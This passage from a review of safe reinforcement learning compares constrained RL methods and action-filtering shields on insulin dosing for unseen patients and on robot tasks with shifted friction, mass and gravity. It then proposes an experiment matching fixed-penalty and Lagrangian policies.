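| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

RCPO is Tessler and colleagues' method with an adaptive multiplier. CRPO alternates between raising reward and lowering cost, and CUP corrects each update by projecting it back towards the constraint.

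The time outside the healthy range rose from about 3.5 to 6 hours a day with PPO-Lagrangian, and from about 3 to 5.6 hours with CPO. PCPO did not get worse, but it had hardly learned to control glucose. The other seven lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in the healthy range. The differences between methods are small compared with the variation between seeds, so the table gives little reason to prefer one constrained method for its performance on new patients.

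Training on a single patient is a severe test. It is realistic if a hospital has data on very few people, but a policy trained on many patients might lose less when treating new ones. The study also uses clinical measures rather than the cost that the algorithms were limiting, so its results show that treatment became less safe but not whether average cost passed 100. None of the eight algorithms in the study uses a fixed penalty.

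### What a shield restored

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a program that checks the policy's actions before the agent takes them. It works as follows:

1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield calls for carbohydrate and blocks insulin.
2. If glucose is at least 80, the shield takes the policy's most likely insulin doses, pairs each with every possible meal size and predicts the glucose that would follow.
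3. It makes a pair much less likely if the predicted glucose falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold, which is set somewhat below 180.
4. If it finds no danger, it leaves the policy alone.

The predictive check is off between 60 and 80, because small errors in that range led to repeated, unnecessary corrections. A network makes the predictions by combining several learned patterns of glucose change, weighted to fit the patient's recent record. The shield therefore uses information about the new patient that the policy never learned to use.

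These are the times in range with the shield, with the gain in percentage points in brackets:

| Condition | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, pump | 85.6% (+8.1) | 85.5% (+4.7) |
| Type 2, pump | 93.0% (+14.2) | 95.1% (+13.5) |
| Type 2, no pump | 81.8% (+4.5) | 80.0% (+5.2) |

The gains of 13–14% highlighted in the paper's summary are only for type 2 patients with a pump. Averaged over the three conditions, PPO-Lagrangian gained 8.9 points and CPO 7.8. That is a large part of what they lost on new patients, but the two sets of results do not match exactly, since the gains imply unshielded averages of 77.9% and 79.1%, which are higher than the figures for unseen patients in the earlier table.

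With PPO-Lagrangian, the shield made glucose more variable for type 2 patients without a pump, even though their time in range improved. It could do little for PCPO because it chooses among actions to which the policy already assigns high probability. A simpler shield with fixed rules often did worse than no shield. It corrected high glucose too aggressively, causing low glucose that prompted extra meals.

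Kwon and colleagues prove that an action the shield permits will keep glucose at or above 70 with high probability, provided that the predictor rarely overestimates glucose by more than 10. The implemented shield is looser than the theorem assumes, because it makes flagged actions less likely instead of forbidding them. Its mildest setting cuts the odds of a flagged action by a factor of about 150, so a policy that strongly favoured the action may still choose it. The theorem also does not cover the range in which the predictive check is switched off, or events such as unannounced meals that make the predictions wrong.

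### Hidden changes in friction, mass and gravity

In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with the Point and Car robots from Safety-Gymnasium, on the Goal, Button, Push and Circle tasks. They varied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction between episodes. In training, each quantity ranged from 0.3 to 1.7, presumably as a multiple of its normal value. In the test, each was either between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and there were more obstacles. The cost limit was zero. They trained each method for two million steps with three seeds and tested each policy for 100 episodes.

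CPO and Sauté RL kept their cost rates low in the new conditions but earned little reward. The other existing methods, including PPO-Lagrangian and RCPO, varied widely across seeds and did not consistently balance return and safety. Sauté RL applies a constant penalty once the cost budget is used up, so these results also indirectly compare a constant penalty with an adaptive multiplier. The constant penalty looks safer here, but it also replaces the normal reward, and Sauté RL was already cautious in training.

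The existing methods received the true values of friction, mass and the other quantities as inputs. Unlike the colliding agent on the grid, these robots had the information they needed, but they still performed poorly. Providing the friction value evidently does not help much if the network was never trained at that value. The added obstacles may also have contributed, because the test changed dynamics and obstacles together.

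The shield in this study estimates the dynamics from recent movements, without access to the true values. It samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each one leads and subtracts a safety margin that grows when recent predictions have been poor. It then picks one of the safest actions, or the least dangerous one if none passes the safety check. The shield gave the most consistent balance of low cost and high return when combined with a change to the training objective that steers the policy away from costly actions. The shield increased the computing time per episode by 5% to 45%.

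The paper also proves that the long-run cost rate is at most 0.02 if a safe action is always available and predictions fall outside the margin at most 2% of the time, the setting used in the experiments. That rate amounts to 20 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode, only slightly below the customary limit of 25, so the evidence for the shield comes mostly from the tests.

A shield also needs accurate information about hazards in the new environment, and it can keep the agent from completing its task. On the grid with the blocked route, Jin and colleagues first tried a shield that replaced every unsafe move with a stop. The agent no longer hit the obstacle but stayed in front of it indefinitely. When they let the shield look further ahead and revise the agent's choices, the agent found a way round. Their method relies on a separate safety check that can recognise the new obstacles, which the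 paper assumes the designer can supply.

### The comparison that would settle it

The two driving studies put fixed penalties and Lagrangian training through the same change of environment, but each used a single penalty and did not match the methods on training cost. A better experiment would compare policies that are equally safe before anything changes:

1. Train the same base algorithm with many fixed penalties, and with ordinary and PID-Lagrangian methods at several limits, using at least ten seeds for each setting.
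2. Measure every finished policy on 1,000 new episodes under the training conditions, and pair fixed-penalty and Lagrangian policies that have nearly the same average cost and return.
3. Measure the pairs again on fresh episodes, to remove matches that were due to luck.
4. Freeze the policies and change one thing at a time: the layouts, the number of hazards, the friction, then the sensor noise.
5. Compare how much average cost rises, how many episodes exceed the limit and how much return is lost.

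If the matched policies get worse by the same amount, the choice between a penalty and a limit does not matter for deployment once the policies are equally safe in training. If one group does better, the first thing to check would be how far its policies stay from hazards. Researchers could apply the same procedure to CPO and to the 2019 transfer tests, resuming training after the change instead of freezing the policies.

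If Spoor and colleagues kept the trained policies from their 2026 sweep, much of this experiment would need only new test episodes.
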